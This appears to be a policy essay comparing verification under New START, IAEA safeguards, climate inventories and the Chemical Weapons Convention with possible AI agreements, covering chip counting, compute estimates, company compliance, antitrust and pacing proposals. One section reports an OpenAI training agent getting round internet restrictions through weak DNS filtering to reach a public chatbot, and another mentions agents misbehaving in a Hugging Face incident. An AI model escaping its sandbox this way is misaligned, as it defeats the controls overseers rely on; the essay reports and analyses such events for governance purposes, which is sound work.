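On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six American companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers: internal controls on frontier models, a team to check the controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The accord creates no legal requirements, though it says that turning these measures into law may eventually make sense. Trump called it morally binding and said companies should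 police themselves.

The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that each company has now agreed to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls in place and "aim" to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

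These dates make the accord easier to check than the 2023 commitments, which had no way to monitor whether companies kept them. But under the text quoted in the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), auditors are to assess whether controls "are operating as intended", not whether they are strong enough, so a company with lax standards could pass. None of the four layers requires the company to publish what the auditor finds.

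The accord will also change some companies more than others. When Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks in 2025, OpenAI already had a board committee that could reverse safety decisions, and Anthropic had promised outside reviews of its compliance about once a year, so parts of the accord require little new from either company. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each scored 10 per cent on outside audits, so hiring an auditor could be a real change for them.

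## Counting objects and relying on self-reported inventories

A government that limits its own weapons, emissions or AI will want to know whether others are doing the same. Arms inspectors count or measure physical items, such as missiles or plutonium, and compare the result with what the owner declared. Under the climate treaties, each government calculates its own emissions, and reviewers look over the calculation. An AI agreement could use either approach, because chips can be counted and training compute can be calculated.

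### How New START worked

New START's ceiling of 1,550 deployed warheads was harder to check than its limits on launchers, because satellites can't see inside a missile. The 1991 START treaty had dealt with this by having each side count the other's launchers and assume that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads, usually the most its owner had tested it with.

New START counted the warheads on each missile, as the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2019) explains. This was more accurate than assigning every missile of a type the same number, but identical missiles could now have different counts, so each side needed details that only the other could supply. Each bomber still counted as a fixed number of warheads because neither country routinely keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers, so inspectors would have found nothing to count.

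Every six months each side declared its totals and the number of warheads at each base. Every missile and bomber had a unique identifier, usually its factory serial number, which inspectors could read. The two sides notified each other when a missile moved between sites or a new solid-fuel missile was about to leave its factory. A missile found anywhere but its listed location would itself be a violation, so a country that cheated would have had to keep extra missiles away from every declared site. By 2012 the two countries had exchanged more than 2,300 notifications, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update*. They had also agreed not to interfere with each other's satellites (U.S. State Department, 2010).

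Each side could make 18 inspections a year, ten at bases with deployed weapons and eight at places such as storage depots and test ranges. At a missile base, the hosts first gave the inspectors a list of how many warheads each missile carried. The inspectors then chose one missile, and the hosts opened it to show the re-entry vehicles, the cones that hold the warheads. The hosts could cover the vehicles to hide their design, but the inspectors could still count them. Because the hosts had to hand over the list before they knew which missile the inspectors would pick, any false entry risked being discovered.

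If a fraction *f* of the missiles carry extra warheads, the chance that ten random picks find at least one of them is:

*chance of detection = 1 − (1 − f)¹⁰*

If one missile in ten carries extra warheads, the chance of finding such a missile is 65 per cent, but it falls to about 10 per cent if only one in a hundred does. The inspections were therefore much better at deterring large-scale cheating than at finding a few extra warheads. Both governments could accept this because a few more warheads would make little difference when each side had about 1,550.

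### Russia's suspension

The United States and Russia stopped New START inspections in March 2020 because of the pandemic. The Arms Control Association's *Russia Suspends New START* recounts that Russia barred inspectors from its sites in August 2022, citing problems with its own access to American ones. On 28 February 2023, Russia suspended the treaty and stopped sending data and notifications. The United States responded by withholding its own. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, officials in Washington understood that Russia would still respect the treaty's ceilings and give notice of ballistic missile launches.

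American intelligence could partly make up for the loss. The U.S. State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024. But it judged that Russia was probably close to the warhead limit for much of the year and may at times have exceeded it by a small number. According to the Arms Control Association's *Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces Under New START*, Russia had declared 1,474 warheads in March 2022 and 1,549 that September, in its last declaration. The United States could not certify that Russia was complying, though it did not conclude that the violations threatened American security.

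A party to an AI agreement could also shut out inspectors while promising to respect the ceiling. The other side would then depend on what it could see from outside. The United States and Russia could see a great deal this way because they had watched each other's missiles for decades.

### Accounting for nuclear material

The IAEA's safeguards work more like an audit. A plant's operator records how much nuclear material it starts with, receives and sends away, then measures what is left. Inspectors check the records and take measurements of their own. The calculation, as the IAEA sets it out in its safeguards glossary, is:

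*material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock*

If a plant starts the year with 500 kg, receives 200 and ships 150, it should have 550 kg left. If it finds 547, then 3 kg are unaccounted for. For separate items such as fuel assemblies, the difference between the expected and actual inventory should be zero. For powders and liquids it rarely is, because every measurement has some error and material sticks to pipes.

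The agency judges how much missing material matters using the "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which somebody might be able to make a bomb after losses in manufacture. It is 8 kg of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235. The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into bomb components. The estimate is 7–10 days for plutonium metal and 3–12 months for low-enriched uranium, so inspectors have to check the metal much more often.

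Accounting becomes less useful as plants get bigger. The agency expects an error of about 1 per cent when a plant that extracts plutonium from spent fuel balances its accounts. If the plant handles 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Enough plutonium for several bombs could disappear without the accounts looking unusual, so inspectors also use seals, cameras and more frequent checks.

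### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Iraq had belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969, and IAEA inspectors visited its Tuwaitha research centre twice a year. According to *IAEA nuclear inspections in Iraq* (Thorne, 1992), the buildings they inspected took up little more than a quarter of the site. Thorne led one of the missions that the UN Security Council ordered in 1991, after Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War.

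The accounts of declared material held up well. In May 1991 the first inspection team quickly located most of it, including fuel Iraq had buried in farmland during the bombing. But at another site, Tarmiya, inspectors noticed a huge electricity supply and rows of identical distribution cabinets, which didn't fit Iraq's claim that it made transformers there. Veterans of the Manhattan Project studied photographs of the buildings, and it became clear that Iraq was enriching uranium with giant magnets, a method the United States had long ago abandoned.

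Iraqi soldiers then refused to let the second team into a military camp. Two inspectors climbed a water tower, saw a convoy leaving by the back exit and alerted colleagues. They chased it by car and photographed nearly a hundred vehicles loaded with enrichment equipment. In July, Iraq admitted to working on three enrichment methods. It also declared nearly 400 tonnes of natural uranium that it had never reported. The IAEA counts 10 tonnes of natural uranium as one significant quantity, so this was about forty significant quantities, although Iraq would still have had to enrich the uranium.

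These inspectors had intelligence from national governments and the Security Council's authority over a defeated country, both of which ordinary inspectors lacked. The IAEA began a reform called Programme 93+2, which PNNL, an American government laboratory, attributes to the agency's failures in Iraq and North Korea. The reform led in 1997 to the Additional Protocol, an extra agreement that states can sign. Under the protocol, according to the Congressional Research Service's *States' Obligations Under Additional Protocols to IAEA Comprehensive Safeguards Agreements*, inspectors can ask to visit places the state has not declared, usually with 24 hours' notice, and some parts of declared sites with only two hours' notice. By the IAEA's count, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements also had an Additional Protocol in force in June 2025.

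In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) found no known major failure of this stronger system, whereas the older one had repeatedly missed undeclared facilities. However, a secret plant that nobody has found would not appear in the record. Legal rights also do little good if a government ignores them. In November 2026 the agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran had declared the year before but never let it inspect (Reuters, *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says*, 2026). The agency did not know exactly where the plant was (The Jerusalem Post, *UN nuclear watchdog raises alarm over uninspected Iran uranium enrichment plant*).

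### How a country calculates its emissions

Nobody measures a country's greenhouse gases as they leave millions of chimneys, engines and cows. Governments calculate them instead:

*emissions = activity × emission factor*

The activity might be tonnes of coal burned, and the emission factor is the amount of gas released per unit of activity. Besides its assessment reports, the IPCC publishes methods and default factors for these national inventories. Under its defaults, a million tonnes of a common type of coal contain about 25,800 terajoules of energy and emit 94.6 tonnes of carbon dioxide per terajoule when burned, or about 2.4 million tonnes in total. Countries can replace the defaults with their own factors, or with detailed models and measurements at individual plants.

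The method works well when sales records show how much fuel people bought and chemists know how much carbon it contains. It works much less well for leaking gas pipes, where neither number is certain. Even the figures for coal can be badly wrong without anyone cheating. In 2015 Zhu Liu and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the coal China burned released about 40 per cent less carbon per tonne than the IPCC's default factor implied. They also found that China had used more energy than its statistics showed, but their estimate of its 2013 emissions was still 14 per cent below those in other leading inventories.

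The Paris Agreement requires most countries to include an inventory in the reports they submit every two years, the first of which were due at the end of 2024. They must use the IPCC's methods, explain where their data came from and estimate the uncertainty. The full rules cover seven gases or groups of gases. Developing countries that lack the capacity can report on three, and the poorest countries and small island states can decide how much to submit. Expert reviewers check whether a report follows the rules and suggest improvements. They may visit a country if it agrees, but they cannot inspect a power station without notice, as an arms inspector might inspect a missile base.

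### When the atmosphere disagrees

Scientists can test some of these reports by measuring gases from towers, aircraft and satellites. For methane, they have found much higher emissions than governments reported. Ramón Alvarez and colleagues (2018) estimated that the American oil and gas industry leaked about 60 per cent more methane in 2015 than the government's inventory showed, probably because the inventory missed large leaks from faulty equipment. Evan Sherwin and colleagues (2024) used nearly a million aerial measurements of oil and gas sites in six American regions and estimated emissions at about three times the official figure. The International Energy Agency found in 2022 that the world's energy industry emitted about 70 per cent more methane than governments had reported.

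HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that factories produce when they make a refrigerant, is a clearer case in which some reports must have been wrong. National reports implied that emissions fell by 87 per cent between 2014 and 2017, mainly because China and India said they had nearly stopped releasing it. Kieran Stanley and colleagues (2020) found from air measurements that global emissions in 2018 were higher than ever. HFC-23 emissions were relatively easy to check because the gas has almost no natural sources.

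Carbon dioxide emissions are much harder to measure by satellite because plants and soils absorb and release far more of the gas each year than people emit by burning fuel. A satellite may detect the plume from a large power station, but it can't yet measure a whole country's emissions with much precision. Some gaps between governments' figures and independent estimates come from differing definitions. Giacomo Grassi and colleagues (2021) found that governments' figures for net emissions from land and forests were about 5.5 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year lower than those of global models, largely because governments take credit for carbon that forests would have absorbed anyway.

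Jesse Ausubel and David Victor compared verification in arms control and environmental treaties in *Verification of International Environmental Agreements* (1992), published the year governments adopted the climate convention. Environmental treaties relied mainly on governments' own reports, with little of the intrusive inspection that arms control had developed by then. The difference is defensible because cheating on a climate treaty usually does less immediate harm. If a small country under-reports its methane by half, the climate hardly changes and scientists have years to find the mistake, whereas a hidden missile force could decide a war within hours.

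Checks therefore need to be stricter when a single undetected breach could do more harm, or do it faster. Governments could track job losses from AI fairly well even with flawed national statistics. A ban on dangerous training runs would need checks closer to those in New START, since one secret run might defeat it.

### How many chips a training run needs

Advanced AI chips suit this kind of accounting because each is a separate object that can carry a serial number, and a large training run needs thousands of them. In the IAEA's terms they are items, like fuel assemblies, so none should be unaccounted for.

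Training compute, by contrast, is a calculated figure, much like a country's emissions:

*FLOP = chips × useful operations per second × seconds*

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in California's law, needs about 32,000 chips if it lasts 90 days and each chip delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so each chip performs about 3.1 × 10²¹ operations in that time. Under the same assumptions, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, where the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues would begin its ban, needs only about 320 chips.

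An H100 achieves roughly this rate with 16-bit arithmetic when it spends some of its time waiting for data. With less precise arithmetic, the same chip might perform 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, and the larger run would then need about 13,000 chips and the smaller 130. A developer that reports its own training compute can thus be wrong by a factor of two or three if it assumes the wrong rate, just as China's coal figures depended on the emission factor. Counting the chips avoids that error but doesn't show how much computation they performed.

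The larger run would be much easier to find. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws about 1.4 kilowatts, the larger run uses about 45 megawatts, as much as 37,000 American homes. An unexplained load of that size would be a clue like the one at Tarmiya, though inspectors would still have to distinguish a secret data centre from a factory or an ordinary cloud provider. The smaller run uses about 450 kilowatts and could fit inside an unremarkable office building.

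Small errors in a national count would also matter more at the lower threshold. If a country has three million of these chips and loses track of 1 per cent, 30,000 are missing. That is nearly enough for one run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, or for more than ninety runs of 10²⁴. Some of the missing chips would be broken, resold or in a warehouse, but an inspector couldn't assume all of them were.

Time matters too, as it does with plutonium. A cheat with 3,200 hidden chips could still finish the larger run in about two and a half years. An AI agency would therefore need its own "significant quantity", a number of chips that depends on how long they could stay hidden. To stop anyone completing a 10²⁴ run in the 30 days between two inspections, the agency would have to notice if about 960 chips were missing.

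### Methods for checking what chips do

Inspectors can know where the chips are without knowing whether the owner is using them to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions with a permitted one. Baker's nuclear case study concentrates on mechanisms built into the chips. It draws on a proposal by Yonadav Shavit in which each chip occasionally records a snapshot of the model it is training. The developer keeps a log of the whole run, and inspectors examine a sample of chips and repeat short stretches of the training to check whether the snapshots match the log. As with missiles under New START, the owner must commit to an account before knowing which part inspectors will test.

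Baker concludes that, with enough preparation, verifying AI treaties would be no harder than the problems nuclear negotiators solved. The United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile bases, which suggests that companies' possible fears of inspectors stealing their secrets could be overcome too. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspections would be about the same as for nuclear safeguards, or lower. But the preparation would be substantial. Engineers would have to develop affordable, tamper-resistant ways to check chips without exposing private data. Governments would also need to start with a limited system and expand it, as the superpowers did when they inspected medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

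This is a reasonable argument that the problem can be solved, but it provides little evidence about whether governments will want to solve it. Baker acknowledges that they are probably less willing to accept costly inspections for AI than for nuclear weapons. The estimate also covers training on large numbers of specialised chips and assumes that nobody can get round the rules by using ordinary ones.

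Two later reports go into more detail. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and four co-authors, describes six largely independent layers of checks. One uses security features inside chips, two use separate devices attached to the hardware, and three rely on people, including whistleblowers. Any one layer might fail, but a cheat would have to defeat all six. However, engineers had not yet built some of the technology or tested it against a determined opponent. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, considers how rival states could check compliance with rules on large data centres without trusting each other's word. It also finds that much of the groundwork remains to be done.

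The table lists the main methods. The last column is a rough judgement of how ready each would be if governments agreed on a treaty now.

| Method | What it could reveal | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and electricity records | Large data centres | Usable now, weak against small or disguised sites |
| Sales records and serial numbers | Who owns which chips | Partly usable, with gaps for chips already sold |
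| On-site inspection | Whether declared chips are present | Needs legal access more than new technology |
| Devices that monitor network traffic or power | Whether chips are training or answering questions | Needs development and hostile testing |
| Security features inside chips | Which computations a chip performed | Needs new or modified chips and years to replace old ones |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects and forbidden research | Usable now, but depends on protecting those who talk |

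Monitoring devices may be the most useful of the less developed methods, because inspectors could add them to existing data centres. Chips training a large model together exchange far more data than chips answering separate questions usually do, so traffic between groups of servers can help distinguish the two. But some kinds of training need less communication, and much of today's training consists of having a model attempt tasks and rewarding its successes. From outside, these attempts look much like ordinary use.

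A newer article, AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, is more confident about simple techniques. It argues that inspectors who worked alongside staff, questioned them and examined the equipment could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. That is plausible for a declared data centre. But inspectors in Iraq also understood the buildings they were allowed to enter well, and the enrichment programme was elsewhere. An AI agency would need the right to visit undeclared sites from the start, and governments would have to share intelligence about where to look.

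### What a chip count leaves out

Some important factors in AI, such as algorithms, have no counterpart in missiles. Better algorithms get more capability from the same chips, which makes both chip counts and compute ceilings less useful. An inspector can confirm that every chip is in place without learning anything about the algorithms.

Counting large data centres also fails to track copied weights. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did, so a stolen model could run in a small data centre even if inspectors had accounted for every large one in the world.

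Inspectors also cannot determine the purpose of a computation by counting chips or operations. They could learn more by reading the data and code, but those are what companies and armed forces most want to keep secret. A treaty that restricted computations by purpose would therefore require giving inspectors much deeper access than one that only limited the size of a run.

Behaviour is even harder to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) gives the example of a 1987 treaty that banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off. Any trained expert could repeat the measurement and compare it with an agreed standard. Fujimoto and Benz argue that AI has no equivalent for detecting harmful outcomes in advance, and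 that methods for examining a model's internal workings are not yet mature enough to produce evidence all experts would accept.

Their objection applies to agreements about what AI systems may do, and much less to limits on how many chips a country may use. But counting chips alone would not have revealed the break-in at Hugging Face, since an inspector with a complete list of OpenAI's computers would have found nothing out of place.

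## Private companies as the parties that must comply

A treaty binds the states that join it, so the United States would have to use a statute, a licence or a contract to make a private company such as OpenAI comply with an international limit. If OpenAI disobeyed, the other parties to the treaty would complain to the US government. An AI agreement therefore depends on each government's ability and willingness to control its own developers.

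### How arms and climate treaties reached companies

Arms control had the easiest version of this problem because a weapons maker's main customer was usually its own government. Under the 1987 treaty on medium-range missiles, Soviet and later Russian inspectors spent 13 years watching the gates of a plant in Magna, Utah, where Hercules, a private company, had made motors for the Pershing II, one of the banned missiles. Hercules lost some orders because of the treaty, but it could not have sold the missile to anyone else without its government's permission.

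Civilian nuclear operators are businesses, which makes them more like AI developers. A state signs a safeguards agreement with the IAEA and requires its operators by law to cooperate. An operator can hardly refuse, since it needs a licence from the same state to run a reactor. It also has little reason to refuse, because safeguards do not limit how much electricity it sells.

The climate treaties imposed no duties on fossil fuel companies. Governments could impose duties on companies through their own laws. In 2005, for example, the European Union began requiring power stations and factories to surrender an allowance for every tonne of carbon dioxide they emitted. But many companies fought against a climate treaty, because a successful one would reduce sales of coal and oil. The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby group whose members included Exxon, campaigned against binding targets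 before Kyoto. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound rich countries but not developing ones. Company lobbying, trade unions and fear of foreign competition all influenced that vote.

### Inspectors in chemical plants

The closest precedent for AI is probably the Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997. It bans an entire class of weapons, and international inspectors visit private factories under it because ordinary industry uses some of the same substances. Phosgene, a poison gas used in the First World War, is now a raw material for plastics. Thiodiglycol, an ingredient of some inks, can be turned into mustard gas in one step.

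Each member must make the treaty's prohibitions part of its criminal law. It must set up a national authority, which collects companies' declarations and passes them to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). About 80 countries have declared close to 5,000 industrial plants that are open to inspection. The quantity that brings a plant into the system depends on how dangerous the chemical is. For most ordinary organic chemicals, inspections start above 200 tonnes a year. In a typical year before the pandemic, the OPCW carried out 241 industry inspections. At that rate, the average plant could expect one about every twenty years, though inspectors visited plants with riskier chemicals more often.

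The treaty protects trade secrets by giving commercial plants two to five days' notice of inspections and binding OPCW staff to secrecy. Any member can also demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site in another member's territory, though none ever has. During such an inspection, the host may cover equipment, log off computers and limit chemical tests to whether a banned substance is present. The United States added its own protections, which bar samples from leaving the country for analysis and let the president refuse an inspection on grounds of national security.

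An AI inspectorate would have far fewer companies to visit than chemical weapons inspectors do, and it could keep staff at each of them permanently. Its task would be harder in other ways. A limit on frontier AI would restrict the developers' main product, whereas the chemical weapons ban took away almost nothing that companies wanted to sell. The ban also restricted members' trade with countries that stayed out. American chemical companies helped test the inspection methods and lobbied for the treaty, and their association warned that staying out could cost them up to $600 million a year in exports.

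Trade secrets are also harder to separate from evidence of compliance in AI than in chemical manufacturing. An inspector can test an ink factory for mustard gas without learning how it makes ink cheaply, but may have to see an AI company's training method to check whether it is permitted.

### What Washington did in 2026

The American government has shown that it can restrict AI companies quickly without a treaty. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models entirely for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and divide it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities were similar to those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Nolan describes the government restricting and releasing models with few rules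 and little transparency. According to *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (PYMNTS, 2026), plans to vet models left some people in the industry wishing for the kind of regulation President Biden had favoured.

These orders show that a government can stop an AI company from selling a product, but they are a poor substitute for a treaty obligation. Export controls mainly determine who may use a model, so they do little about a developer's own internal tests. Other governments also can't rely on restrictions that officials impose and lift case by case, for reasons they don't publish.

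### Companies that ask for limits

Unlike the oil companies of the 1990s, two of the leading AI developers have asked for international limits on their own industry. In June 2026 Anthropic published an essay on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors. Felstead (2026) recounts in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the company expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It wanted several well-resourced developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions. They would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who decides. Anthropic thought a pause by one company would only change who was in front.

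OpenAI followed within about a week. Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organisation that could coordinate action, including "slowing frontier development when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. A month earlier, OpenAI had supported a global body led by the United States with China as a member (The Express Tribune, *OpenAI floats idea of global AI watchdog*, 2026).

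In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that governments regulate frontier models for now as they do aircraft, with mandatory tests and the power to block a release. He added that the most powerful systems might soon be more like "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter measures.

On 28 July, employees of the leading companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The letter had 1,134 signatures at publication, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and more people signed later. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

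The share of employees who signed the letter varied by company. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* (Mowshowitz) cites a count of 9.8 per cent at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google DeepMind, with almost no signatories at xAI. Many signatories were senior, so the letter is better evidence of what research leaders think than of what most employees think. Not every company agreed. Meta's chief scientist signed, but on the same day its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, complained that his rivals' talk was "overwhelmingly filled with doom".

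Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, answered the signatories, "They could just stop." This is a fair challenge to people who run the companies, but less fair as an argument against the letter, which asked for a way to make everyone stop together.

### Amodei's plan and the waiting period

By September, Amodei wanted to slow AI development immediately. His reasons, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), were that AI was speeding up its own development and that more capable agents that behaved as badly as those in the Hugging Face incident could take over much of the internet within 6 to 12 months. He proposed three steps. Each company would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would seek an agreement with China and other authoritarian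 states. Anthropic committed to the first step.

In November, Amodei (2026) turned this into an outline for American legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He still called a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators at every frontier company, and government power to block training as well as releases. His most unusual proposal was a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a much stronger model to help build later ones.

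A wait of 75 days delays progress by less than 75 days, because the company can go on using its previous model:

*delay = wait × (1 − research speed with old model ÷ research speed with new model)*

If the new model would double the speed of research, the company does in 75 days what it could have done in 37.5, and so loses 37.5 days. If the model would make research only 25 per cent faster, the company loses 15 days. The rule therefore delays a company most when AI is accelerating fastest, which is sensible. The word "stronger" is the rule's weak point, because a developer could make many small improvements and argue that none was large enough to trigger the rule.

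Writing for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) estimated in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that a wait of 60 to 90 days would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two months if the rule started in January 2027 and covered every small improvement. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, which Lifland expects would delay full automation by about two weeks if it continued. Both estimates are medians from a model with very wide ranges. Lifland supports waiting periods but thinks many years of slowdown are necessary, which would require an agreement with China. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, was much harsher about the 14 days. He supposed that a dangerous model might be six generations away, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

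Checking such a rule would be a job for people inside the company, since a count of its chips would not reveal a breach.

### OpenAI stops for eleven days

On 20 September an agent in one of OpenAI's training runs got round the company's internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. After failing to reach a search engine directly, it exploited weak filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into addresses. OpenAI said its monitoring raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it three minutes later. The company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models and using them with tools, as IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) reported. The pause, its second in three months, ended on 1 October, but OpenAI abandoned the run in which the escape happened.

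Sinofsky was therefore partly right, since a company can stop by itself. But the pause lasted only eleven days, too short for a competitor to gain much, and customers kept their access to ChatGPT throughout. OpenAI also decided when to stop and when it was safe to start again. The pause is good evidence that a developer can halt work quickly after a clear warning, but much weaker evidence that one would stop for a year because of a danger its staff disagreed about.

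### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture means that an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but says his proposals all benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that in his personal opinion, companies asking for both regulation and an antitrust exemption wanted "barriers to entry" to protect their position.

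Karpf's best argument concerns the evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks admit supervisors because the law requires it. Karpf doubts that evaluators who work in Anthropic's offices for a fraction of its employees' pay would stay independent for long, since they might apply for jobs there. He also quotes a critic who says that Anthropic can revoke any authority held by METR, Amodei's example of a suitable evaluator.

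This objection is strong against Anthropic's current practice but weaker against the law it proposes, which would require every frontier company to admit evaluators. Nuclear power regulation is a better model than either. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at power plants and has traditionally moved them to another site after at most seven years. The plant's owner pays fees to the commission but does not choose the inspectors or set their wages.

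Amodei's other proposals fit the charge less well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him saying that states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that obeying the new rules should not protect a company from being sued. A company that only wanted to shut out competitors would have little reason to ask for either. Still, whatever their motives, large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones. The chemical companies also had selfish reasons to support their treaty, but that did not make the treaty worse, partly because they didn't employ the inspectors.

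### Why rivals may not agree to slow down

American competition law may forbid the companies from slowing down together, even if they all want to. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the good and bad effects of most such agreements, but when competitors agree to limit output, courts usually condemn the agreement without considering the competitors' reasons. Felstead points out that a joint pause would look very much like an agreement to limit output.

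He examines a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities. Other developers then stop work on similar models until somebody has found and fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is little legal risk, because there is no agreement. If the companies sign a contract with notification, verification and penalties, the risk is high, because the features that would make a pause reliable would also prove that an agreement existed. A middle version, in which each company hires the same auditor separately, is easier to defend.

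Safety may not be a valid defense under antitrust law. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's claim that competitive bidding would endanger the public. A court might treat catastrophic risk from AI differently, but few company lawyers would want to test this, because a losing defendant can owe three times the damage it caused.

*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a suit that four consumers filed on 18 September, accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. The complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. Amodei had written that some safety discussions would need a narrow antitrust waiver, and Altman replied two days later that OpenAI would not wait for one. The plaintiffs treat the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew of the antitrust risk, but they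 do not allege that the safety concerns are false.

An antitrust exemption looks unlikely. In October the Trump administration dismissed the companies' request as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Most of the specialists who contributed to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed a formal exemption, though many wanted guidance from the antitrust agencies. One noted that industries have long used safety to justify standards that harm competition.

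Felstead's cleanest solution is for Congress to order developers to stop when their models cross specified thresholds, because obeying such an order would not be a conspiracy. He doesn't expect Congress to pass this law soon. It would also leave Chinese developers free to continue unless Beijing ordered them to stop too. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with the same difficulty by agreeing that each would pass its own law.

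## Assessment and negotiation timetables against the pace of AI

Governments willing to pass the laws an AI treaty needed would first have to agree on the treaty, and probably on the evidence behind it. The IPCC takes six to seven years to produce each round of reports, according to Oweke. The main arms and climate treaties took about two to twelve years from the opening of talks to entry into force. Leading AI companies release new models every few months, so a body that kept to either timetable would spend much of its time on models that hardly anyone still used.

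### The dispute over the IPCC's next reports

Drafting and review take up much of the IPCC's time, but governments can cause further delay. Since early 2024 they have been arguing about when to publish the three main parts of the seventh assessment, which cover climate science, the impacts of warming and ways to cut emissions. The dispute is over whether to publish in time for the second global stocktake under the Paris Agreement, which ends at a summit in late 2028. Most governments accepted an early timetable that would have met this date, but Carbon Brief reported that a few "strenuously objected", and the panel makes decisions by consensus.

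Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the October meeting in Addis Ababa names India, Kenya, Russia and Saudi Arabia among the most vocal supporters of waiting until after the stocktake to publish the reports on impacts and emissions cuts. Delegates reduced seven possible timetables to four, which are listed in Bomzan's *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December* (2026). The fastest would finish in September 2028 and the slowest in July 2029. Varadhan's *Top global climate science body suspends meeting without deal* (2026) reports that the impasse has lasted nearly three years, so governments have spent far longer on the dispute than the ten months between the fastest and slowest options. Even the fastest would deliver only the first of the three reports before the stocktake's technical phase ends in June 2028.

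The slower timetable has some advantages. The panel chose its authors only in August 2025, and a compressed schedule would leave them less than three years. Small delegations would also struggle to review three very long reports in quick succession. But Saudi Arabia and Russia export oil and may prefer a stocktake without new findings on how to phase it out.

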